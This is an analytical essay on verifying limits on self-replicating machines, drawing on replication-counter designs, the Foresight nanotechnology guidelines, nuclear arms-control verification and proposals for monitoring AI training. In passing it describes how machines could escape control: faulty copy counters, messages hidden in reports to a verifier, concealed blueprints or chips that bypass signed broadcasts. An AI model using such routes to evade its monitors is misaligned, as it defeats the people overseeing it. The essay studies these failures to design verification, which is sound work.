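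If the copies inherit the fault, no strip in that line ever gets shorter, and the number of machines in the line triples every round. The compliant machines stop after the thirteenth round, but the faulty line keeps growing, so it can outnumber them without being better at anything.

Ellery identifies a second weakness in his design. The strip would be reliable on its own if each machine built only one copy per round. To build two copies with strips of the same length, the machine also needs something like a toggle switch to count the copies within the round. If this switch fails, the machine can keep building copies without removing another cell, which Ellery compares to cancer. The strips would still end the copying after 13 rounds, but they would no longer limit the number of machines. If every machine inherited the fault and built ten copies per round, there would be 11^13 (about 35 trillion)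 machines by the end.

As a last layer of safety, Ellery suggests storing a computer virus in the machine's memory that activates when the machine starts a third copy in the same round. The virus would disable the neural networks that control the machine by rewriting them to output their own connection strengths, which would ruin their ability to do anything else. Ellery prefers this to setting all the connections to zero because he worries that tiny metal whiskers could grow across the gaps in the circuits. The virus would need its own way of counting copies, because a trigger that relied on the broken switch might never fire. A verifier could set off the virus in a test machine on Earth, but could not test it in a working factory without disabling the factory.

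A simpler solution is to allow only one copy per round, so the machine doesn't need the second counter. The population would then pass one million after 20 rounds, compared with 13 rounds for two copies. The extra rounds may not be a disadvantage, although Ellery treats the slower growth as one. If a machine builds its copies one at a time, and the first copy waits for the second before it starts copying, 13 rounds take as long as building 26 copies in succession. Single copying takes only as long as building 20, so it would be both faster and safer. Two copies per round are quicker only if the machine can build them at nearly the same time.

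The parties would also need to agree on how to calculate the permitted total. For exploring the Galaxy, Ellery suggests 24 rounds with two copies per machine, and gives the resulting population as 424 billion. But his formula, the same as the one for the lunar factory, gives

3^24 = 282,429,536,481

or about 282 billion. The larger figure matches a formula that Ellery (2022) gives in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, which adds together the populations after every round:

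3 + 9 + 27 + … + 3^24 = 423,644,304,720

This sum counts a machine again in every round it survives. For 13 rounds, the same method gives 2,391,483 machines instead of 1,594,323. If a licence used the higher figure as its cap, the operator could have about half as many machines again as the correct total without breaking the licence.

### Six ways to prevent runaway copying

In *To evolve or not to evolve*, Ellery and the computer scientist A. E. Eiben propose several layers of protection, assuming that any one of them might fail. They designed these measures to control the machines, not to prove anything to an outsider, so the last column of the table covers what a verifier could check.

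| Measure | What it is meant to prevent | What a verifier could check |
|---|---|---|
| Build every machine in a central plant | Exponential growth | The output of one site |
| Withhold sodium and chlorine from Earth | Further copying | Cargo at launch |
| Withhold metals from a central lunar depot | Further copying | Traffic at the depot |
| Fix the connections in the neural networks | Learning new behaviour | The design, before launch |
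| Stop machines transmitting to one another | Pooling of computing power | Radio signals near the site |
| Use error-correcting codes | Changes in the blueprint | The blueprint's hash, if the machine can report it reliably |

A central plant would be by far the easiest of these to verify, but at two machines per round it would make only 26 in 13 rounds. Ellery and Eiben reject the idea as impractical because it gives up most of the benefit of machines that copy themselves.

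Keeping the neural networks' connections fixed would be difficult because the machines would print their own analogue circuits, and no two circuits would come out exactly alike. Ellery and Eiben acknowledge that the connections might therefore need fine-tuning. A mechanism for fine-tuning could also allow a machine to learn, and a verifier could hardly distinguish fine-tuning from learning from outside the machine.

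The ban on transmitting is easier to monitor, since a receiver in lunar orbit could pick up forbidden radio signals. However, the machines would still have to send reports to the verifier, and they could hide messages to one another in those reports. They could also communicate by cable or light.

### Withholding supplies

The two supply measures rely on materials that are hard to find on the Moon. Sodium and chlorine are scarce there, so the factory would import salt from Earth. Ellery and Eiben expect that without it the factory could not make silicone plastics, clear glass or some of the magnets for its motors, or maintain the process that extracts metals from rock. Under the second measure, a central depot would distribute tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from asteroid material near the lunar south pole. Without these, the machines could not make tool steel or the vacuum tubes in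 their electronics.

Inspectors could weigh the salt before each launch. If each copy used 1 kg of salt, the permitted copies would need about 1,594 tonnes. The operator would have to send this in many shipments, which would give the verifier many chances to compare the amount of salt with the number of machines.

Recycling would make this comparison less reliable. The chemical processes in the design recover some of the salt, so the number of copies a tonne supports depends on how much they lose. If the operator cut the loss to a tenth, the same shipments would support ten times as many copies, or slightly more than two extra rounds. An operator could also stockpile salt before the verifier suspected anything. Withholding salt would then have no effect until the stockpile ran out.

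The metal depot would be easier to monitor, because one robot inspector there could record every visit. The verifier would also have to make sure that the machines had not found another source of the same metals. But the depot would be harder to run. In the thirteenth round, 531,441 machines would need metal for their copies. If the round lasted a year and each machine came once, one would arrive every minute on average. Ellery and Eiben warn that such supply hubs would become bottlenecks.

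The salt measure would not work on Mars, where the soil contains plenty of salts. For an interstellar probe, Ellery says that error-correcting codes would be suitable but supply cut-offs would not. That is true of supplies that somebody has to keep sending, but a probe could leave with a fixed stock of parts it cannot make and divide them among its descendants. At one gram per copy, the parts for 13 rounds of copying would weigh 1.6 tonnes, and those for 24 rounds would weigh about 282,000 tonnes. A built-in stock might be practical for a small population of probes, but not for one that fills the Galaxy.

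### Keeping the blueprint intact

Each time a machine copies its blueprint, it may get some bits wrong, including those that control the counter. If the error rate per bit is R and the blueprint has L bits, the chance of a perfect copy is

F = e^(−RL)

Suppose the blueprint has 10 million bits, which would take up about 10 cubic metres of core memory. Ellery and Eiben describe an error rate of 10⁻⁹ as routinely achievable in space systems. At that rate F is about 0.99, so one copy in 100 contains a new error. Copies also inherit their parents' errors, so after 13 rounds about 8% of the machines, or 132,000, would have at least one error if errors did not affect their ability to copy themselves.

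Ellery and Eiben therefore recommend a rate of 10⁻¹⁵ for a population of about a million. With the same blueprint, the chance of a copying error anywhere in the population would then be about 1.6%.

The machine could achieve such a low rate by storing every bit five times and taking a majority vote. The result is wrong only if at least three of the five are wrong. If each has an error probability p of 10⁻⁶, the chance of this is about

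10p³ = 10⁻¹⁷

because there are ten ways to choose three of the five. This method needs five times as much memory. Other codes are much more economical. Spacecraft often use a Reed–Solomon code, which adds 32 check symbols to every 223 symbols of data and can correct up to 16 wrong symbols.

These safeguards assume that errors are independent. A worn copying head could make the same mistake in all five versions, and the vote would not catch it. The codes do not protect the hardware either. An intact instruction to remove a cell is useless if the removal mechanism has jammed. The codes also cannot stop the operator from writing a new blueprint with valid check symbols.

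Error correction makes the blueprints much simpler to check. If every machine should have exactly the same blueprint, the verifier needs only one reference hash for all 1,594,323 machines. A different hash would indicate either a copying error or a deliberate change. The counter strip gets shorter with every round, so it has to be separate from the part that the machine hashes.

Another approach is to make errors fatal instead of correcting them. Guidelines from the Foresight Institute, an American non-profit that promotes nanotechnology, recommend encrypting the blueprint so that any copying error turns it into random data. A flawed copy then can't build anything. In the example with an error rate of 10⁻⁹, the 132,000 flawed machines would never exist, and about 1.46 million sound ones would remain.

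Freitas and Merkle quote a warning from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that "error tolerance is the root of all evolvability". A machine could still repair the few copying errors it can, as long as it rejected any copy that still contained one. For a verifier, a design that stops a line of copies whenever their accuracy is uncertain seems preferable, because a mistake then leaves too few machines rather than too many.

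### Machines that wait for instructions

A machine can also copy itself without containing a blueprint. In the broadcast architecture that Freitas and Merkle describe, a transmitter sends instructions one at a time, and the machine follows them to assemble a second machine. Both machines then follow the next series of instructions, and the population grows with each repetition. The operator can stop the copying by ending the broadcast, or change the instructions so that the machines build something else.

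The machines can be very simple. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* discusses a design by Merkle in which a microscopic machine can barely interpret a command such as moving its arm by a nanometre. An ordinary computer outside it does the calculations.

A broadcast is safer than a counter in that copying stops if the broadcast fails, whereas a failed counter lets copying continue. Freitas and Merkle give a modest example of this principle from BattleBots, a televised contest in which fighting robots must cut power to their motors and weapons within one second of losing their radio signal. Robots that can act autonomously must also have a clearly visible light that shows when they are doing so. A built-in veto is less dependable, at least in biology, where "terminator" genes meant to stop modified crops from spreading have had only limited success.

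In a broadcast system, the verifier could monitor the transmitter instead of every machine. If each round required one complete series of instructions, a receiver near the lunar factory could count the rounds. The operator might encrypt the instructions, but the parties could design the machines to obey only instructions signed by both the operator and the verifier. The operator would then need the verifier's permission to start a round, so the verifier would not have to detect forbidden rounds afterwards.

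The verifier would also need to be sure that no machine had a hidden copy of the blueprint. Ten million bits would fill 10 cubic metres of core memory, but a modern chip the size of a fingernail can hold many thousands of times as much. A single machine with such a chip and a transmitter could send instructions to all the others. The requirement for two signatures would help only if each machine checked them properly.

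A pure broadcast system, in which the machine has no computer and takes its instructions from Earth, would hardly work at interstellar distances. The machine could not deal with an unexpected rock by itself, and an operator on Earth would need 8.48 years to see the problem at the nearest star and correct it. The probe could instead carry its blueprint but require a new code from Earth for each round of copying, reporting the end of one round and waiting for permission to begin the next. The population could then grow at most threefold every 8.48 years, so the signal delay would slow the copying instead of letting it get ahead of control from Earth. But a probe that bypassed the code check would already have everything it needed to keep copying itself.

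Freitas and Merkle call a replicator "inherently safe" if it cannot survive mutation, cannot evolve, and does not compete with living things for resources. They argue that national and international law should prohibit any replicator that does not meet this standard. The definition sets no limit on numbers, so an operator could keep broadcasting instructions to machines that meet it until there were far more of them than the operator had agreed to build.

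### The Foresight guidelines

The Foresight Institute's guidelines originated at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. They concern molecular nanotechnology, the proposed use of tiny machines to build objects with atomic precision. The first public version appeared on 14 June 2000, according to the institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000).

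One main principle is that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. A lunar factory that depended on imported salt might meet this requirement. An interstellar probe could not, because its purpose would be to copy itself from whatever materials it found near another star.

The guidelines also recommend programmed termination dates, dependence on broadcasts, and artificial "vitamins", substances that the machine needs but cannot find in nature. They advise routing control signals throughout the device so that parts of it will not work separately. These features would make a stolen or stray machine less dangerous, but the operator would know how to change them.

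The advice that replicating systems should be traceable and leave audit trails is more useful for verification. Suppose each machine in the lunar factory carries a signed list of its ancestors and of every copy it has built. No list should contain more than 13 ancestors, or show more than two copies in one round. Inspectors who examined one machine would also learn the identities of its parent and its copies, and could ask the operator to account for them. Even a small sample might therefore reveal machines missing from the operator's official list. The machines must not be able to forge the signatures, which is another reason to use a trusted chip.

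The guidelines are voluntary, and Jacobstein's 2006 draft presents them as scorecards on which organisations rate their own compliance from 0 to 5. Self-rating might encourage good practice, but it is not outside verification. The Foresight Institute did suggest random inspections and financial incentives such as cheaper insurance. Its participants did not endorse a treaty, partly because a ban that was 99.99% effective would leave the technology to the few who evaded it.

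Jacobstein thinks that treaties may become easier to verify, at least if the verifiers have better technology than the parties they check. That condition could be hard to meet, because an operator able to build a self-copying factory would probably be among the most advanced organisations in the field. He also acknowledges that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most guidelines and built-in controls.

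The guidelines had a limited effect on American law. Freitas and Merkle report that in 2003 the House of Representatives passed a bill calling for a study of safe nanotechnology, including self-replicating machines and their release into nature. The final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible.

### Should anyone release them?

The argument over releasing replicators began with the question of whether extraterrestrials exist. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that any advanced civilisation would explore the Galaxy with self-replicating probes. Since none had turned up in the solar system, he concluded that no such civilisation existed. In 1983 the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman replied that no prudent civilisation would release such machines, because it could not be sure of controlling them.

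Ellery sides with Tipler. He estimates that probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could spread across the Galaxy in about a million years, a short time compared with the Galaxy's age. He thinks the technology is so useful that some civilisation would develop it despite the dangers. A civilisation might want to scout for places to settle, gain an advantage over rivals or protect itself against a disaster at home. Sagan and Newman's explanation requires every civilisation to resist these temptations, because one civilisation's probes would be enough to fill the Galaxy.

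This is a strong point about the Galaxy as a whole. Even if each of 100 civilisations had a 99% chance of not releasing probes, the chance that none of them would is only 0.99^100, or about 37%. But the point does not show that releasing the probes would be wise, and it has less force for a single planet, where the first operators would probably be few and their launches hard to hide.

Ellery also argues that a machine could copy itself out of control only if it could inspect and redesign itself and write its own programs. He says designers could easily leave out those abilities. His paper on the replication counter, published the same day, undermines this argument, because in it a faulty second counter is enough to cause runaway copying without the machine redesigning anything.

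Runaway copying might also end by itself. According to Ellery, Kowald argued in 2015 that copying errors would build up over the generations until the probes no longer worked. Ellery replies that error-correcting codes can make copying as accurate as the designer wants.

A simple calculation suggests that Ellery is right if the codes work as planned. Suppose that each probe builds two copies and then wears out, and that any error in the blueprint is fatal. The line will tend to grow only if more than half of the copies are perfect. For a blueprint of 10 million bits, this requires an error rate below about 7 × 10⁻⁸ per bit. At 10⁻⁶, which Ellery and Eiben give as typical for spacecraft communications, only about one copy in 22,000 would be perfect and the line would soon die out. At 10⁻⁹, 99% would be perfect.

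A verifier cannot rely on copying errors to stop a well-designed machine. Error correction protects the instructions that enforce the limit, but it would equally protect a harmful instruction that the operator had put in the blueprint from the start.

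## What past agreements show

No agreement has limited machines that copy themselves, but states have been checking one another's weapons from a distance for more than sixty years. They have learned which limits they can check with sensors alone and which require on-site inspection. They have also often agreed to limits without any check. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by level of oversight and found that nearly 40% have none. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

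*Verifying Compliance* (Silverstein, 2023) surveys a century of treaties to find methods that might support limits on anti-satellite weapons, and identifies five common practices. The last column of the table applies them to distant machines.

| Practice | Example | Use for a distant machine |
|---|---|---|
| States report on themselves | Greenhouse gas figures under the Kyoto Protocol | Works at any distance, if the operator is honest |
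| Parties inspect one another | New START | Mostly before launch |
| An organisation inspects | Nuclear safeguards | Mostly before launch |
| States use their own sensors | American-Soviet arms agreements of 1972 | Good for position, poor for decisions |
| An international body runs sensors | The network that listens for nuclear tests | No comparable network tracks spacecraft |

Some treaties rely on only one of these practices. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their long-range missiles and missile defences, and used only satellites and other national sensors to check compliance. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the Soviet side rejected inspections for fear of espionage. Satellites were adequate for counting missile silos, which are large and stay in one place.

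### Three inspections or seven

The American and Soviet governments began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in 1958. Distant instruments had a good chance of detecting explosions in the air or under water, but seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake without a visit to the site, which might settle the question. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that by early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering three such inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven.

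Daley regards both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept. Suppose seismometers left 100 unexplained tremors a year, ten of these were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites to visit at random. Seven visits would then have a 53% chance of reaching at least one test, compared with 27% for three. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but governments would still have to decide what chance was high enough.

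The governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and they never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year prohibited tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground tests, which would have required inspectors. Negotiators dealing with distant machines could likewise limit only what outsiders can observe. The drawback in 1963 was that both sides went on testing underground.

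In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Silverstein notes that drafting the core of the treaty took little more than a month, but that estimating the size of an explosion from its tremors depends on assumptions about the rock and water at the site. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, with a protocol that added measurements at the test site. In one method, technicians bury a cable near the bomb and estimate the size of the explosion from how fast the shock wave crushes the cable.

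The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban all nuclear explosions, but it has not entered into force because some of the required states have not ratified it. Its network of about 300 sensors already operates, and Baker reports that it detected all six of North Korea's known tests. This is good evidence that the sensors work, but weaker evidence that they would catch a state trying to hide a test, because North Korea announced its tests. A state could, for example, muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Daley says opponents of a ban assumed that this would be easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences of being caught.

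The nearest equivalent in space would be a ban on destroying satellites with missiles launched from the ground. The United States promised in 2022 not to conduct destructive tests of such missiles, and by September 2023, 35 countries had made similar commitments. A verifier would look for the launch and then for fragments of the satellite. According to Silverstein, only the United States can detect missile launches worldwide, and no state has complete coverage of objects in orbit. Even with better sensors, a verifier would usually have proof only after the satellite had been destroyed. A ban on destructive tests by weapons in orbit would be harder to verify, because analysts would have to distinguish an attack from an accidental collision.

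A round of copying on the Moon would be much harder to notice than a nuclear explosion or a cloud of debris. In that respect it is more like removing a few kilograms of metal from a factory, which nuclear safeguards aim to detect.

### How seals and cameras keep a record

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check it. For each area of a plant, the inspectors compare the operator's accounts with what they find:

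missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

Small differences in a state's accounts of its nuclear material can come from measurement error. The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to notice the loss of enough material for a bomb, which it puts at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors typically return every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, to detect a diversion before a state could finish a weapon. According to Baker, the agency aims for a 90–95% chance of detection for the most sensitive material at declared plants. Some critics consider the quantities too large and the intervals too long.

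Seals and cameras cover the time between visits, so inspectors do not have to remeasure everything. A traditional metal seal closes over the ends of a wire. The agency records unique marks inside the seal before use and checks them again after an inspector removes it, which makes a counterfeit hard to pass off. An electronic seal sends light through a loop of optical fibre and records the time whenever someone opens the loop.

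The cameras sit in tamper-evident housings and take pictures at set intervals. If moving a container takes an hour, a camera that takes a picture every ten minutes captures it about six times. The camera signs each picture digitally so that the agency can detect any alteration. At some plants the equipment sends data to the agency over a secure link, so the agency can learn of a fault before its next visit. But states have resisted too much openness, and Baker mentions cameras without live remote feeds as one precaution against espionage.

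Like a seal applied before launch, this equipment shows only what happened after an inspector first measured the material. Inspectors must also be able to return to repair a camera or to measure the material again after a gap in the record. A verifier could put similar equipment beside a machine on the Moon, but restoring a broken record there would be much harder.

### How the record broke in Iran

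Iran first interrupted part of this record in February 2021, when it began withholding recordings from some of the agency's cameras. In June 2022 it removed 27 cameras. Inspectors could still measure uranium at the enrichment plants, but they could no longer establish how many centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) Iran was making. A later visit to known sites would not reveal centrifuges that had gone elsewhere, and losing count of copies at the lunar factory would create a similar problem.

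A much larger gap followed the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025. Before the attacks, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Afterwards Iran shut them out, and the agency lost continuity of knowledge of the uranium at the affected sites. The missing record covers 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% and 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels. At 60%, the 440.9 kg would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 times the agency's 25 kg threshold. This matches what the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said in Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, that Iran could build as many as ten bombs if it chose to.

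A deal reached in Cairo in September 2025 briefly reopened some undamaged facilities to inspectors, including the Bushehr power plant and a research reactor in Tehran. Iran stopped carrying it out after the United Nations reimposed sanctions later that month. A second war began on 28 February 2026. That September, the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that inspectors visited Bushehr the same month but could not enter any other facility.

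In its report of 13 November 2026, the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. This is not a finding that Iran diverted any. Financial Express' *Where is Iran's enriched uranium?* explains that confidence in the declared stocks falls the longer inspectors cannot track them. Iran still owes the agency a special report on the material's location and condition, but inspectors could not rely on that report until they had found and measured the uranium.

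Iran first removed some of the equipment, and a war later ended the access on which the rest depended. Neither loss resulted from a technical failure. The operator of a lunar factory could likewise dismantle the verifier's sensors. If the factory completed one round of copying a year, a monitoring gap as long as Iran's could hide an entire extra round. To work out what had happened, the verifier would need the machines' ages or a trustworthy copy of their replication counters.

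### Counting warheads under New START

Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not how many warheads each missile carries. New START, which limited both missiles and warheads, therefore combined satellite monitoring with inspections and data exchanges. The United States and Russia declared where their missiles and bombers were, identified them by serial number, and notified each other of changes. They also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites.

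Each side could make up to ten inspections a year at sites with deployed weapons, and up to eight more to check weapons that were not deployed, including those the other side had converted or eliminated. During an inspection of deployed missiles, inspectors could choose one and count its warheads. The host opened the front of the missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

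Ten missiles a year is a small sample. If one missile in ten carried more warheads than declared, a random selection of ten would have a 65% chance of including at least one. If only one in 100 did, the chance would be just under 10% in one year and 63% over ten years. The quota was therefore much better at exposing widespread cheating than at exposing a few extra warheads.

Baker explains why a detailed declaration is useful even if the other side might lie. If a state declares a number for every base, an inspector can expose a false figure with a single visit, whereas disproving a national total requires visits to many bases. The operator of the lunar factory should likewise declare each machine's location, parent and remaining rounds, not only the total population. An inspector could then check a few machines against the list and use cameras to look for any missing from it.

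Earlier treaties also allowed the two sides to watch the exits of missile factories. At three sites, teams of 30 people lived nearby and examined anything leaving that was large enough to contain a banned missile, but did not enter the factory. New START dropped this practice, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful. Watching exits would work poorly for a machine that builds copies beside itself, because the copies never have to pass through a gate.

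Inspections under New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. The two countries can still photograph each other's silos by satellite, but they no longer have the right to open a missile and count the warheads. Their promise under the treaty not to interfere with each other's satellites has also lapsed.

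### A good record with few tests

Baker finds that the strongest widely used systems for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, limiting American and Russian arsenals, and banning nuclear tests have had no known major failures. They detected all known attempts at serious violations, of which there were at most a few. This is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because the numbers are so small. A system that caught three violators out of three could still have a true detection rate as low as 37% at 95% confidence. Some successful violations might also remain unknown, although Baker argues that states often want others to know about their nuclear weapons, since secret weapons can't deter anyone.

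Weaker verification systems have failed. The IAEA's original safeguards concentrated on declared plants and missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Some of Iraq's secret work was done in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed how far that work had progressed, states created the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and lets them collect samples. At three suspected sites in Iran, inspectors found processed uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain.

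The IAEA still depends heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to find undeclared sites, and it has no equally thorough method of its own for searching a whole country. In 2021 it was still assessing whether 60 of the 132 states with both kinds of safeguards agreement had undeclared nuclear material or activities. Undeclared self-copying machines would probably also be more dangerous than declared ones, and few people would be near them to pass on a tip.

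### Evidence that could help an enemy

An operator may refuse inspection even if it intends to comply. Jane Vaynman and Andrew Coe argue that information that proves compliance can also expose weaknesses an enemy could exploit. Vaynman develops the point in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021). If a state reveals its military bases so that others can check for banned weapons, it also gives them a list of targets.

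An agreement is possible only if the operator can tolerate the least access that would reassure the verifier. In 1963 the United States was asking for at least seven inspections a year, while the Soviet Union was offering three. Better sensors can close such a gap if they let the verifier see enough from outside, but they can also widen it by revealing more of the operator's secrets during an inspection.

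Vaynman distinguishes monitoring that a state can do alone from monitoring that needs the other side's permission. If a satellite already photographs a base, using the same pictures to check a treaty creates no new risk. An inspector inside the base does create one, because even dust collected on a shoe might reveal something useful. The inspected state will accept such a visit more readily if it can control what the inspector's equipment records and confirm that the equipment records nothing else.

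Inspectors can sometimes check a limit without learning what the host wants to keep secret. The soft covers used under New START let them count warheads while hiding the design. Researchers have also proposed a way to confirm that two warheads have the same design without revealing it. The host loads a detector with the negative of a reference warhead's image. If the inspected warhead matches the reference, the two images cancel out and leave a uniform blank, so the inspector learns only that they match. A similar test might suit the copies of a lunar factory, since they should all be identical. But no method can hide a machine's location from an inspector who needs to find it.

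Military action in Iran followed IAEA findings in 2025 and again in 2026. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks. The sequence alone does not show that inspection data helped either state choose targets, but the suspicion that it did gives Iran a reason, or an excuse, to keep inspectors out.

Daley warns that these problems can reinforce one another. An operator who fears espionage restricts the data, which leaves the verifier less certain. The verifier then asks for more access, which makes the operator more fearful. Advances in analysis may make this worse, because data that seem harmless today might reveal secrets in ten years. A distant machine would be especially exposed, since its operator could not easily change the equipment after discovering that its reports revealed too much.

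### Proposals for agreements on AI

Researchers have drawn on this history to suggest how states could verify limits on developing advanced AI. They usually propose limiting the amount of computing used in a training run, the long calculation in which an AI model learns from data. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods for finding forbidden training runs and undeclared data centres. The table groups these methods by what they require.

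| Methods | Do inspectors need to enter a building? | After launch of a distant machine |
|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | No | Still possible |
| Whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial records | No, but the methods need staff, power supplies, borders or banks | Little use if the machine supplies itself |
| Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers | Yes | Only at sites on Earth |
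| Chips that report their location or forbidden use | Probably, to check the chips and their protection | Possible if the chips came from Earth and the link works |

Three of the ten methods are inspections of buildings, and the two that use special chips would probably need inspections as well. Baker expects inspectors to check that each chip has the agreed mechanism and that nobody has tampered with it. For a distant machine, they could do this at the chip factory or before launch, but they could not check again later.

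*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes estimating a chip's location from how quickly it answers signals from several servers. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,500 km from the server, since the signal must travel there and back. The operator can delay an answer but cannot make it travel faster than light, so a chip on the Moon could not appear to be on Earth. A chip on Earth could appear to be on the Moon if it waited 2.6 seconds to answer, unless the verifier also checked the direction of the signal. Anyone who stole the chip's secret key could answer for it from a different place.

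The same report suggests accounting for what the chips did. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, which gives 7.2 million chip-hours. If the operator can prove what the chips did for 7 million of these, the remaining 200,000 are too few for a forbidden training run that would need a million. The verifier could test the operator's records by repeating some of the calculations in a data centre that both sides trust. A probe could send home records for the same kind of test, but the accounting would fail if the probe had built extra chips that nobody knew about.

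Another proposal is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. The chips in a group of 128 could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside world. They could then answer users' questions in text but could not efficiently join thousands of other chips in a large training run. The verifier would need physical access to check the connections but would not need to read any code. In a satellite, inspectors could examine the cables before launch, though a fast radio or laser link might later carry the data instead.

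Baker is cautiously optimistic about verifying limits on AI training. States have accepted inspectors near secret centrifuges and missiles before, and inspecting data centres might have similar costs to nuclear safeguards. He recommends starting with a limited system that states can strengthen later, as they did with IAEA safeguards, and developing ways to check chips without exposing secrets. Starting with a limited system is much less useful for a distant machine, because the operator may be unable to add sensors or let in inspectors after launch.

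Under Daley's more modest proposal, the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and allow monitoring, without agreeing to cap what their AI systems can do. This would give each side some warning of the other's progress, but a state that expected a lasting advantage from being first would have little reason to take part. The amount of computing is also an imperfect measure of capability, since better methods can produce a more capable model with the same computing.

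In Daley's view, monitoring must detect a forbidden training run before the model is finished and copied, which is similar to Nitze's demand for detection in time. On Earth, inspectors might enter a data centre while training was still under way. Many of the technical methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* are not ready, but the paper argues that physical inspections can often take their place. Inspectors could not visit a probe near another star, so any method of verifying its behaviour would have to be working before the probe left.

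## What verification demands of designers

Most checks on a distant machine depend on features its designers built in before it left. Nuclear engineers have the longest experience of designing for verification, which they call safeguards by design.

### Safeguards by design

*Basic Principles of Safeguards by Design* (Whitlock, 2024) describes a voluntary practice in which a nuclear plant's designers and the IAEA can start talks earlier, while the designers are still choosing the layout. A state that has placed all its nuclear material under safeguards must already send the agency preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a plant.

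Much of what the IAEA wants is mundane. *International Safeguards in the Design of Uranium Conversion Plants* recommends reliable power and data lines throughout the plant, good lighting at all hours, and a clean electronics room that the agency can lock. Pipes should be visible, and containment walls should have few openings. The points where inspectors attach seals should belong to the original structure, because if a bracket is welded on later, somebody might remove it without breaking the seal. Designers should also leave room for newer instruments. Inspectors start checking before the builders pour concrete, and later walk through the plant looking for features missing from the drawings.

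The case closest to a distant machine is the CANDU, a Canadian type of reactor that operators refuel while it is running. Inspectors cannot reach the fuel between the reactor and the storage pool, so from the late 1970s engineers developed monitors that detect fuel leaving the core and counters that register each bundle, and made them part of the standard design. A lunar factory could have a similar counter at a point that some essential part of every copy has to pass. The comparison is limited because inspectors can look at the bundles once they reach the pool, and technicians can repair a broken counter.

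### What late changes cost

According to Whitlock, brackets, cable ducts and sealing points cost little to add early on but are expensive once the design is final or the plant is built. A common engineering estimate is that developing the first concept for a system accounts for about 8% of its lifetime cost but commits the owner to 70–80% of it.

In the early years of nuclear safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency received notice of a new plant only six months before it opened, according to *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009). By then, engineers had to fit any monitoring equipment into a finished building. At Japan's Tokai plant, for example, which began separating plutonium from used fuel in 1978 and has since closed, early attempts to add safeguards were either unusable or inadequate, according to *Designing and Operating for Safeguards*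 (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010).

The agency began work on a much larger Japanese plant, Rokkasho, in 1987 and saw preliminary designs very early, but the project still needed expensive corrections. The operator's contracts made design changes difficult, and the agency could not yet specify in detail what it needed. To save money and space, the agency shared many instruments with the Japanese authorities, and some with the operator, but most of these had few or no features to prove that their data were genuine. Adding them later raised the total cost significantly. The agency also started on its own data software much too late, which forced costly changes to how the operator sent its declarations. The finished plant had more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance cameras.

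Early talks are of limited use unless the verifier already knows what it wants. At Rokkasho, the parties could at least pay to correct their mistakes. The designers of an interstellar probe would need the verifier's complete list of requirements before they finalized the design, because nobody could add a forgotten sensor later.

### Making satellites easier to follow

Satellite licences already contain some design requirements of this kind. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses the radios on commercial satellites. The rules that resulted from its *Mitigation of Orbital Debris in the New Space Age* (2020) require applicants to explain how they will identify a satellite after its release. The FCC presumes that a satellite in low orbit can be tracked if its smallest dimension is more than 10 cm.

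In July 2026 the FCC adopted new licensing rules, Part 100. FOD News (2026), a trade site, reports that every licensed operator must now continuously send precise data on its satellites' positions and velocities to the US Space Force or an approved company. Operators had previously shared such data voluntarily. However, *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), the FCC document that contains the new rules, also lists orbital data sharing among its subjects for further proposals, so some details were probably still open.

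Position data meant to prevent collisions would also help a verifier check a limit on where a machine may go. An operator could send false positions, but radar or telescopes could expose them.

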